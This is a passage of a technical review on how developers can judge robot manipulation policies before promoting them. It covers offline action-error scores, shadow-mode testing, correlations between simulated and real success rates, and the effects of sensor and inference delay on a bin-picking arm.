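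Removing idle frames from the training data raised the success rate of matched Diffusion Policy models from 5 per cent (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49 per cent (34 of 70), yet their action errors looked slightly worse. The errors before and after trimming were calculated on different frames, so a small change between them means little, but they did not reflect the large improvement in success.

The error score was more useful once the arm had started. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, action error had a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success among the rollouts in which it did. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors and succeeded in 71 and 73 per cent of started rollouts, respectively. A moving arm passes through approaches and grasps like those in the recordings, so accuracy on the recordings gives some indication of what it will do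 next. However, the checkpoints were trained on different amounts of data, and SmolVLA's action error followed the number of demonstrations almost exactly, so that number might have predicted success among started rollouts about as well.

Shadow operation could hide the same failure. At the bin, version 2 might propose holding still for the first half second of each pick. If it were in control, the arm would stay where it was. In shadow operation, however, version 1 starts the pick, so version 2 then receives images of a moving arm and proposes sensible movements. The log would contain only a short disagreement at the beginning of each pick, which is easily mistaken for a slightly slower start.

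To detect this failure in advance, Cowling proposes giving the policy the opening frames, recorded before the arm has moved, and working out whether one second of its predicted actions would set the arm in motion. This check has not yet been tried, but developers could run it on live images during a shadow period. That might matter because part of the failure depended on the light. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux and ran most rollouts at 117 to 394 lux. With untrimmed Diffusion Policy, the arm left its rest position in 2 of 50 rollouts in the dim room and in 16 of 50 under brighter light with the same saved models. Recordings made in the training light cannot reveal this effect, but a shadow test in the dim room would at least give the policy the dim images.

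These results all come from one task on one arm in one laboratory. The explanation for the rollouts that never started should apply more widely, since it follows from how people record demonstrations, but how often such rollouts occur could be very different elsewhere.

### Scores that do not depend on the demonstrator

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, tried 67 measures computed from recordings, not just action error. They trained 281 policies from seven families and ran about 1,700 real trials, in which an arm with a five-fingered hand had to pull a network cable's connector out of one socket and insert it in another. To compute the measures, they replayed held-out demonstrations and recorded each policy's predictions at 50 evenly spaced frames. Some measures compared these predictions with the demonstrator's actions. Others described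 the predicted path itself, the model's internal signals or its uncertainty.

With so many measures, a few will match the robot results by chance. Abbas and colleagues so counted a correlation as reliable only if it survived a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, kept its sign when they left out any single policy, and used at least ten checkpoints. The five measures that passed were the predicted path's average speed, length, directness, jerkiness and high-frequency content. They passed only for the insertion skill and only within one policy family, which works from three-dimensional point clouds. Their correlations with successful insertion were between −0.70 and −0.80 over 21 checkpoints. They also correlated with one another at 0.82 or more, so they amount to one score for smooth, direct motion. On the robot, jittery predictions showed up as hovering and misalignment at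 the socket.

None of the five measures captures how closely a policy imitates the demonstrator. Across the same 21 checkpoints, validation loss had almost no correlation with insertion (+0.08). No measure predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which a replay does not reproduce. In a replayed image, the connector sits where the demonstrator's fingers left it, even if the policy's fingers would have pushed it aside.

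A smoothness score would be easy to compute from version 2's proposals in shadow, because it does not require comparing them with version 1's actions. But when Abbas and colleagues mixed camera-based and point-cloud policies, the correlations were weak or changed sign depending on which policies they included. The score could help choose between checkpoints of one design. If version 2 has a different design from version 1, there is no evidence that the smoother one will work better.

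### Closer agreement across 50 simulated policies

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.980 between action error and success across 50 policies, which at first seems to contradict the robot studies. They trained one architecture in five sizes on five amounts of data, from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task, with two random seeds for each combination. They then measured success on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with three runs of 1,150 episodes per policy.

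This design makes agreement much easier to find, because the amount of data varied 58-fold and success rates ran from 14 to 61 per cent. Suppose 50 policies fall into five groups of ten, and every policy in a higher group is better than every policy in a lower one. A score that orders the groups correctly but shuffles the policies within each group at random would still have an expected rank correlation of 0.96 in magnitude. The groups in *WorldToken* overlap somewhat, so the score carried some information beyond the amount of data. For example, the 219-million-parameter model always had a lower error and a higher success rate than the 44-million-parameter model trained on the same demonstrations. Still, ACT's correlation of −0.88 in Cowling's study also looked impressive until Cowling compared it with the number of demonstrations.

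The simulator also had no dim room, and its success rates were far more precise than rates from ten real rollouts. Every policy predicted chunks of the same length, so no model's score benefited from a shorter scoring window.

In this study too, lower error did not always mean a higher success rate when the policies were similar. Giving the model ten past observations instead of five reduced its average error from 0.138 to 0.132, but its success rate fell from 50.7 to 48.3 per cent. At 2,900 demonstrations per task, an 85-million-parameter model with an error of 0.091 succeeded slightly more often than a 649-million-parameter model with an error of 0.084. Yang and colleagues write that the overall trend does not reliably rank nearby checkpoints. A promotion gate usually compares nearby checkpoints, such as version 1 of the bin-picking skill and a version 2 trained with some more demonstrations.

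### Scoring the moments that decide the task

Recorded-data scores can agree poorly with success on the robot partly because most of a recording has little effect on whether the task succeeds. A gripper carrying a bottle across a table can take a high or low path and still deliver it, but a few millimetres can determine whether the grasp succeeds. Carrying takes up more of the recording and varies more between demonstrations, so it accounts for most of the average error.

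Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, therefore score only the critical moments (MSE stands for mean squared error). Their method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model watches each held-out demonstration and marks the intervals in which the robot handles an object, aligns something precisely or does something visibly difficult or risky.
2. The software passes the policy's predictions through the same processing as on the robot, such as averaging the overlapping parts of successive action chunks.
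3. It matches predicted actions to demonstrated ones with a small tolerance in time, so that closing the gripper one step early does not count as an error. In simulation, the best tolerance was a single step; larger ones gradually weakened the result.
4. The score is the median of the remaining errors within the marked intervals.

Over 27 policy checkpoints on a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks, the new score had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, against −0.61 for the ordinary error. The difference was larger for choosing the best checkpoint. The checkpoint with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the most successful one, which also had the best new score. Most of the gain in correlation came from restricting the ordinary error to the critical intervals, which by itself improved the correlation to −0.78. The tolerance in time added little.

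Huang and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real arm. For pouring water and arranging a computer mouse in new surroundings, the score ranked the policies perfectly, though each comparison covered only policies trained on 4, 8, 16 and 32 combinations of object and surroundings. The rankings were less accurate for towel folding and unplugging. Different people had recorded the training and scoring demonstrations for these two tasks, and a policy can get a high error just because it learned another person's style. For unplugging in new surroundings, both the old and the new score had a correlation of +0.40 with success, meaning that policies with higher errors tended to succeed more often.

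Shadow operation inherently has this problem, because it compares version 2 with version 1 rather than with the people who demonstrated the task. If the new demonstrations taught version 2 to approach parts from the left and version 1 approaches from the right, the two will disagree on every pick even though neither is wrong. Scoring only the critical moments would remove some of this noise from a shadow log, but it would not reveal a policy that never starts, because the marked intervals begin after the arm has set off. Huang and colleagues also note that their score does not measure what the policy's actions would cause, penalises valid methods that the demonstrations lack, and suits short tasks better than long ones that need planning or memory.

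### The same question in driving

Driving researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and compared their steering errors on recordings with how often they reached their destinations. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between ordinary squared error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude. Two models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A badly timed turn lasts only a second or two, so it hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

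Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The best alternative formula raised the correlation to 0.65. Keeping the ordinary error formula but adding images from two cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right raised it to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course, so the score covered recovery as well as normal driving. An arm's held-out recordings could similarly include demonstrations that begin from a bad grip. A shadow log would contain such situations only when version 1 got into them.

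Better scoring formulas helped less in harder driving tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the two formulas that had done best in 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a broader measure of driving quality, while a new formula reached 0.69. The paper suggests that the 2018 test may have been too simple.

More recent benchmarks score what would happen if the car followed the software's path, instead of how closely the software imitates the driver. NAVSIM takes a four-second path proposed by the software and checks it against a recorded scene to see whether the car would have hit anything, left the drivable area or made progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results and compared them with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator. Across seven systems, distance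 from the recorded path correlated at −0.36 with the Bench2Drive driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance. NAVSIM's combined score correlated at 0.90 across eight systems. The largest exception was a very cautious system that ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where slow driving loses points.

Eight systems is a small sample, and the published figures may come from slightly different versions of the same system. The other cars in NAVSIM also follow their recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does. For a robot arm, software could likewise check whether a proposed path would hit the wall of the bin. It is harder to check whether the fingers would hold an oily bolt, because that depends on friction and contact, which the geometry of a recorded scene does not contain.

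Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, a developer of driverless taxis. That work found a regular relationship between recorded-data loss and closed-loop failures as data and computing grew within one architecture, but the relationship did not hold across architectures. The manipulation studies show much the same pattern.

### Shadow mode in cars on the road

The best-known use of shadow mode is in Tesla's cars. In a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International reported on in February 2018, Tesla said hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running new features in the background, without control of the vehicle. Tesla compared the features' output with that of its existing driver-assistance system and with what drivers did.

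A fleet of that size can reveal disagreements that a few test cars would seldom meet. Suppose a new emergency-braking feature would have braked hard under a particular kind of motorway sign, but thousands of drivers passed those signs without slowing down. The engineers would have found a false alarm without startling anyone. If drivers swerved around something to which the feature would not have reacted, engineers could look at the images to find out what it had missed.

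Shadow mode would not show how the following car would have reacted to the braking, or where the tested car would have been ten seconds later. The letter describes how Tesla collected data but not how well the disagreements predicted later failures. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) noted that it was unclear whether data from customers' cars was better for training than data from other companies' more deliberate tests.

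*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two methods that Waymo used together. Its engineers re-simulated new software on old driving logs, which is fast and inexpensive. They also let the software drive on public roads with a person ready to take over, and used simulation only to estimate what would have happened without each takeover. Waymo regarded supervised driving as very credible evidence because the tested software was in control nearly all the time, but it considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone. For the bin, the equivalent of supervised driving is a limited release in which the developers reconstruct each intervention in a simulator and estimate whether version 2 would have dropped the part.

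### What a shadow stage is good for

Many useful questions about a candidate policy can be answered without executing its actions. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) estimated a single controller gain by running a policy over recorded demonstrations, which the paper also calls shadow mode. Recalculating the gain from the policy's own rollouts changed it by at most 0.05 and gave equal success rates. The calculation used the effort and energy of the predicted actions, and the recorded situations were close enough to the real ones for that purpose.

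At its most basic, a shadow stage shows whether the software keeps running. If version 2 crashes when a camera drops a frame, or runs out of memory after six hours, version 1 keeps filling the tray while the developers read the error message. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* accepts shadow testing as one way to help ensure that developmental software is safe.

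Live inputs can also expose faults in the format of the data. A test on recordings often loads images with the same software as training did, so it may miss a camera that delivers red and blue in the opposite order, two cameras with swapped cables, or joint angles in degrees where the policy expects radians. Such faults tend to distort every action the policy proposes in a similar way, so they can be seen without moving the arm. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with a real UR5 arm, an offline check did find a systematic fault. The predicted movements were too small because the model had to choose from a fixed set of action values. A version with continuous values moved more smoothly from step to step, but its motion over a whole task was still unstable, and the offline check had not established whether it would be stable.

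Shadow runs are also useful for measuring delay. The log can record the time from image to proposed action on the computer that will be used in deployment, including the slowest cases, when other programs are busy. If versions 1 and 2 share a processor, each may slow the other down, so the developers should also time version 2 alone. These measurements show how late an action would have been, but not whether a late grasp would have missed the part.

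That leaves the disagreements between the two versions, which may be far too many for a person to read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests a way to sort them, using a model Ĉ that predicts the cost of an action a in situation s:

risk difference = Ĉ(s, version 2's action) − Ĉ(s, version 1's action).

A positive value means that the model predicts more risk from version 2's action. The textbook advises continuing the shadow period until this difference is stable across the conditions the system will meet. But if the cost model learned mainly from version 1's picks, it will be least reliable where version 2 does something new, so a reviewer should also check a random sample of disagreements with low predicted risk. Disagreements just before contact deserve more attention than different routes through empty air. The reviewer can often tell from the images that version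 2 was heading for the wall of the bin, or that it had detected a part that version 1 missed. To find out whether version 2's grip would have slipped, the developers can set up the same pick in the test cell and have version 2 attempt it.

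## Studies that run the same policies in simulation and on real robots

A simulator can carry out the grasps that version 2 only proposes in shadow tests, without dropping a real part, and can repeat them a thousand times overnight. That helps only if policies that do well in simulation also do well at the bin. Researchers check this by running the same policies in both places and comparing success rates. In most of these studies, the policies learned from real demonstrations, and the simulator copies the real workplace.

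### Two measures of agreement

Pearson correlation, or r, measures how closely two sets of success rates follow a straight line. With Rᵢ for the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ for its simulated rate, and R̄ and S̄ for the averages,

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

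Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, we look for other policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and note the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 is a perfect ranking. Here is an invented example with four policies:

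| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap in a wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% | 10 points (with B) |
| B | 80% | 40% | 10 points (with A) |
| C | 60% | 20% | none |
| D | 30% | 5% | none |

The real success rates average 65 per cent and the simulated ones 25 per cent. The products of the deviations sum to 250 + 225 + 25 + 700 = 1,200, and the squared deviations sum to 2,100 for the real rates and 750 for the simulated ones. Pearson's r is therefore 1,200/√(2,100 × 750), or about 0.96. MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 5 percentage points, usually written 0.05.

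Both figures indicate close agreement, yet the simulated rates are 25 to 55 points too low. A promotion gate that required 80 per cent in simulation would reject all four policies. A developer who took the best simulated policy would choose B and give up 10 points of real success rate. Halving every simulated rate would leave r and MMRV unchanged, so neither measures whether the simulated rates are accurate.

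The rank correlation in this example is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the simulator ordered A and B correctly but swapped C and D. MMRV, however, would rise to 0.15, because C and D are 30 points apart in reality, so swapping them is a worse mistake.

### Matching the arm and the images

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced MMRV together with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory set-ups. They concentrated on matching how the arm moves and what the camera sees, rather than copying every detail. To match the movement, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints' stiffness and damping until the gripper followed its recorded path. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a drinks can that the real one had picked up. To match the images, they gave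 the simulated robot and objects the colours and textures of the real ones and placed a photograph of the real background behind them.

The study compared six policies on picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. Averaged across these tasks, simulated and real success rates had a correlation (r) of 0.924 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056. When the same policies were scored by their error on held-out recorded actions instead, r was 0.308 and MMRV was 0.375, so the simulator predicted real performance much better.

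Matching only part of the simulated image to the real one could be worse than matching none of it. In the drawer tasks, MMRV was 0.087 with no matching and 0.050 when everything matched, but 0.142 when the background and drawer matched and the robot arm did not. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded at one task with the arm's original simulated colours, but succeeded in 29.3 per cent of attempts with one of the adjusted versions. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X, so the weakness found in simulation was also present on the real robot.

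SIMPLER's photographs work only for fixed cameras, but many newer policies also use a camera on the wrist. Several later systems therefore rebuild the scene in 3D from a video. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured patches and can draw it from any angle. A physics engine calculates how things move. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies in six scenes built this way, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy and scene. The average r was 0.9, and the lowest for any one scene was 0.81.

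Jain and colleagues got those figures after briefly training each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. A test that combined real movement with simulated images suggested that the images were the main problem. The policies were sensitive to missing shadows and slight differences in lighting that people would hardly notice. A developer who uses this method is testing a slightly retrained copy of version 2, and should either deploy that copy or check that the extra training has not changed how it works at the bin.

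In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) also rebuilt a workplace from a short video. They describe GSWorld as another system that combines Gaussian splatting with a physics engine. They tested three policies on placing a block in a bowl and placing two pieces of fruit on a plate. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks (r = 0.98 and 0.99). Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in five of the six comparisons and equal in the sixth. Each policy had 15 trials per task, so each gap amounts to only one or two trials, though all five were in the same direction.

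### Contact and second attempts

A simulator can match a policy's real-world success rate without reproducing how the robot succeeds. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares simulated and real results on eight tasks for one policy trained only on real demonstrations.

| Tasks | r for success rate | r for progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour | 0.96 | 0.99 |
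| All eight, including three precision tasks | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The progress score gives credit for partly completed tasks. Each point in these correlations is a task, not a policy, so the figures show that tasks that were hard for the real robot were mostly hard in the simulator too. They do not test whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly.

The recordings show where the simulator was inaccurate. In putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded in every real attempt and 80 per cent of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed about ten tries. In putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70 per cent of real attempts and no simulated ones. After a failed placement in the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy had not learned to handle folded glasses.

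Errors in contact physics therefore matter most when a failed attempt makes the next one harder. If a simulated bolt slips too easily, version 2 loses only a few seconds when the bolt stays within reach, but it may fail the whole pick when the bolt rolls under another part. Comparing the number of attempts and the time taken, as well as the success rate, would expose some of these errors even on tasks where a failed attempt is easy to retry.

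### Learned video models as evaluators

Rope, cloth and loose piles are difficult for physics engines to simulate. A learned video model, such as the network in *Physical Canvas*, predicts the next camera image instead of calculating how these objects move.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained such models on about 600 real episodes per task, which one person could record in around six hours. They then tested four types of policy, including versions saved partway through training, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on every task except block pushing. Overestimates are more dangerous than the low scores in Sato and colleagues'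 simulator, because they could let a poor skill through a promotion gate.

Wang and colleagues took their 20 starting arrangements per task from the same range of situations as the video model's training data, so the comparison does not show how accurate the predictions would be if a new policy pushed parts into an arrangement absent from that data. The model also takes its own predictions as input, so small errors can accumulate as the simulation lemma describes.

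Other video models have given mixed results. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an open model, often produced impossible images when the gripper touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.22. *RoboWorld* (2026), which presents a newer video model, reports much closer agreement with *RoboArena* (2025), a benchmark that ranks policies by trials on real robots. RoboArena's reference ranking of seven policies drew on 4,284 evaluations. For eight policies, RoboWorld's scores correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard at r = 0.989. The rank correlation was 0.970, about what would result if two neighbouring policies swapped places. The test took the equivalent of 100 hours on one H100 processor, and the language model GPT-4o scored the videos.

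A leaderboard averages over many tasks and rooms, so a simulator's errors in different scenes can partly cancel out. RoboWorld's correlation improved when the trials covered more varied scenes and tasks. Jain and colleagues' simulator had an r of 0.98 with RoboArena overall, but only 0.81 in its worst scene. A developer whose robot will fill one bin needs the result for that bin, which doesn't benefit from this averaging.

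### Changing the simulator or the policy

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators against the same real trials of five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, whereas a study that introduces a simulator normally tests only that one. It varies scene appearance, layout, instruction wording and objects.

| Simulator | Average rank correlation with real trials | Average r | Average MMRV |
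|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's r of 0.924 in its original test did not hold for these newer policies, tasks and robot. VLA-Arena's average covers an even wider range of results. It ranked the five policies exactly as the real trials did when the wording of instructions changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the appearance of the scene changed. In that case, π0-FAST came second in the simulator and last on the robot, while GR00T N1.7 came fourth in the simulator and first on the robot. Each policy had only five real rollouts per task and type of change, so the real rankings are uncertain too.

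In REALM, replacing a banana with a carrot, a cucumber or one of three other objects changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking. *A Practical Recipe* therefore attributes the differences between simulators mainly to their realism, not to small mismatches in the objects. As in Jain and colleagues' work, a little training on simulated data helped, raising REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Too much of this training can fit the policies to fixed movements and hide how poorly they generalise.

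A simulator that ranked earlier policies well can also be inaccurate for a new one. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of reading notes on this research, describes an example from the AutoEval project. The policy Open-π0 failed all 50 attempts at a sink task in a SIMPLER-style simulator but succeeded in 47 of 50 on the real robot. So if version 2 of the bin-picking skill has a new architecture, good agreement between simulated and real results for version 1 and its predecessors is weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for version 2.

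### RoboDojo

The largest recent comparison, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture. Published in July 2026, it reports results for 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks, and for ten of those policies on 18 real tasks with three models of two-armed robot. Most policies had 150 attempts at each simulated task. On the real robots, each had ten attempts per task, or 180 in all. Operators restored the same stored layouts for every policy, and three people scored each recording without knowing which policy it showed.

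The tasks were possible but hard for the policies. The best simulated success rate was 8.8 per cent, for Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, while experts steering the simulated robot succeeded 76 per cent of the time. On the real robots π0.5 did best, with 12.8 per cent, and human operators succeeded every time. These are the overall success rates of the ten policies that took both tests:

| Policy | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
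|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.52% | 3.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.18% | 3.9% |
| StarVLA-α | 3.24% | 1.7% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 2.96% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 1.53% | 1.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.31% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.08% | 7.2% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.63. The strongest policy and the two weakest have the same rank in both, but InternVLA-A1 moves from eighth to second. All 13 of its real successes came from three of the 18 tasks: stacking bowls, standing bottles upright and storing an object in a safe. It could have ranked much lower with a different set of real tasks.

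Chen and colleagues did not design the simulated and real tasks as matched pairs. The models also learned the simulated tasks from simulated demonstrations and the real tasks from real ones, so the table compares designs and training methods, not the same trained model in simulation and on a real robot. A disagreement between simulated and real results may come from the tasks, the training data or the physics, and RoboDojo cannot separate these causes. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing a model from a simulated leaderboard, because the developer also has to train it on different data for a different task.

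**Randomised scenes.** Twelve of the simulated tasks had a standard version and a randomised version, which varied the backgrounds, lighting and objects and added up to 25 items of clutter. All demonstrations of these tasks came from the standard version, but the policies also trained on 100 demonstrations of simple picking in varied scenes. Scores, which include credit for partial progress, were 65 to 100 per cent lower in the randomised version for 29 of the 30 policies. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, rose from 0.03 to 0.06 out of 100. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest standard score, 21.98, but fell to 1.57 and seventh place. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in spatial relationships, fell from 21.25 to 6.98, the highest randomised score.

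The physics engine and the robot were the same in both versions, so sandbox results can vary greatly with the scenes developers include. The size of the drop differs between benchmarks. In X Square Robot's tests, the best policy's success rate fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent under conditions unlike those in training. Randomised scores did not clearly predict the real ranking better than standard scores. For the ten policies that also ran on real robots, the rank correlations with real success were 0.75 and 0.74, respectively.

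**Long tasks.** On eight tasks with many dependent steps, such as sorting several objects into their places, the best policy had a score of 25.7 but completed only 14.9 per cent of its attempts. This was one of the better categories for the leading policies, which often completed some stages but not the whole task. Chen and colleagues noticed a related fault in a precision task with a key. Many policies failed to line the key up but made the insertion movement anyway. A test of insertion alone that always began with a well-placed key would have missed this.

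**Behaviour on hardware.** Several policies made the real arms shake or swing, repeated useless movements or lost steady contact with objects, and some occasionally moved dangerously. DM0 was so erratic that people had to watch it closely or step in. Shaking may only lower the score in a simulator, but it can damage a real arm or whatever the arm touches. A sandbox report should therefore include jerky commands and excessive forces, even for rollouts that count as successes.

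### Why a high correlation can mislead

Many of the correlations near 1 are based on very few policies. A random ordering of three policies matches the real order one time in six. If simulated and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give an r of 0.98 or more by chance about 6 per cent of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports a direct check with three policies on a single task, placing a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both. According to the paper, a broader check would require recreating the exact objects, textures and camera positions of many recorded scenes, which is very hard to do accurately.

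Simulated and real results agree more easily when the policies vary widely in ability, as was also true of recorded-data scores. SIMPLER's six policies included one from the start of training and one trained to completion. A few extreme policies can raise the correlation considerably. In RoboDojo, the rank correlation is 0.63 across all ten policies but about −0.1 without π0.5, Spirit v1.5 and DM0. Removing policies on which the rankings agree is bound to lower the correlation, and the other seven had few successes, so this doesn't prove that the simulated ranking is useless. But it gives no evidence that the ranking can separate the similar policies that a promotion gate compares.

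Some studies also increase the number of data points by counting each combination of policy and task separately. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates its correlations over 16 such pairs. Suppose two policies succeed in 90 and 80 per cent of real attempts at an easy task, and in 20 and 10 per cent at a hard one. In simulation, they succeed in 80 and 90 per cent of attempts at the easy task, and in 10 and 20 per cent at the hard one. The simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet r over the four points is 0.96 because the simulator correctly shows that one task is much harder. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for the order of methods within tasks, which would reveal the ranking error.

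The choice of scenes and tasks also limits where the results apply. Researchers usually rebuild the exact room, lights and camera positions of the real trials, so the resulting correlation applies to that room as it was on that day. Li and colleagues chose mostly rigid objects because physics engines handle them well, and X Square Robot's eight tasks also mainly involve rigid objects. Jain and colleagues point out that their scenes leave out the soft objects and complex contact that appear in RoboArena. These results are therefore fairly relevant to a bin of dry steel bolts, but much less relevant to oily bolts or parts in thin plastic bags.

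### When a ranking is enough

Li and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that a simulator will always be an imperfect substitute for reality, and that they aimed to show developers which of two policies is better, not to predict exact success rates. Developers often need only that comparison. A team with 20 saved versions of a skill and time to try three of them on the robot can use a simulator whose success rates are 40 points too low, as long as it ranks the good versions near the top. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that a policy that does much better in their video model will probably do better on the robot too.

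The argument is strongest when the policies share a design, the difference between them is large, and the simulator has already ranked similar policies correctly. It is weaker for a small gain, and it does not show whether version 2 is good enough to work unattended. Suppose version 1 succeeds in 85 per cent of real picks and 50 per cent of simulated ones, and version 2 succeeds in 60 per cent of simulated picks. Version 2 is probably better, but its real success rate could be 87 or 95 per cent. It could even be below 85 per cent if the improvement comes from gripping bolts by the end and the simulator has too much friction there.

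Only real picks can settle that. Pairing a small number of them with simulated picks can also help correct the simulator's bias. Once simulation has narrowed the list to two or three candidates, the real trials may be practical. Chen and colleagues ran all 180 real trials of π0.5 in about 3.4 hours, including scene resets.

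## Experiments on delayed and badly timed sensor data

Many simulators stop simulated time while the policy computes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the policy's action therefore seems to take effect immediately. A policy that needs half a second per decision gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that needs 10 milliseconds. On a real robot, the arm and the parts keep moving while the policy computes. If version 2 of the bin-picking skill is a larger and slower model than version 1, this kind of simulator cannot show how much the extra computing time hurts performance.

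Stationary objects also hide the effects of delay. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLALagBench* that nothing moves by itself in the most popular benchmarks, so a robot that waits for each new action chunk takes longer but can still complete the task. *Reflex* (2026) introduces ReflexBench, which keeps the simulated world moving while the robot waits. The wait is the simulated equivalent of the policy's computing time on real hardware.

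### From the camera to the motors

Wu and colleagues timed a cycle of 127 ms, and the model took only about half of it. Getting the image to the computer and the command to the arm took the rest. A remote server would add network time in both directions.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives timings for a small policy that acts ten times a second. The image takes about 30 ms to reach the computer, and preparation and inference take 5 ms each, for a total of roughly 40 ms. The policy worked well with this delay, but when inference took 60 ms, its movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially.

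Suppose the bin-picking arm now takes parts from a belt that moves at 0.3 metres a second, with a camera that takes 20 images a second. Its sensor data could be badly timed in four ways:

- With a constant delay of 100 ms, a part is always 3 centimetres further along than in the image. A policy can learn to aim ahead by that amount.
- With a varying delay, the part may be 1 centimetre further along or 6. The policy cannot tell which unless it knows when the camera took the image.
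- A part normally moves 1.5 centimetres between images. If one frame goes missing, it moves 3 centimetres, and a policy that assumes regular images would judge it to be twice as fast. If the software repeats the previous image instead, the part seems to have stopped.
- If the camera's clock and the joint sensors' clock differ by 30 ms while the arm moves at half a metre a second, the image and the joint readings put the gripper in places 1.5 centimetres apart.

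Most experiments test only a constant delay.

### Counting the delay in control steps

Researchers usually convert the delay to control steps with the formula

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋,

where δ is the time the policy takes to respond, Δt is the control period, and the brackets mean rounding down. At 50 commands a second, Δt is 20 ms, so a response time of 273 ms gives d = 13. In 273 ms, a part on the belt travels about 8 centimetres.

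*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated response times for the VLA π0 in eight arrangements. The last column applies them to the belt.

| Where the model runs | Response time | d at 50 Hz | Distance a part travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processor, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 | 0.1 cm |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 | 0.3 cm |
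| Fast cloud server over a wired link | 23.4 ms | 1 | 0.7 cm |
| Nearby server over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 | 0.8 cm |
| Consumer graphics card, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 | 0.9 cm |
| Small computer on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 | 1.6 cm |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 | 2.2 cm |
| Slow cloud server over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 | 8.2 cm |

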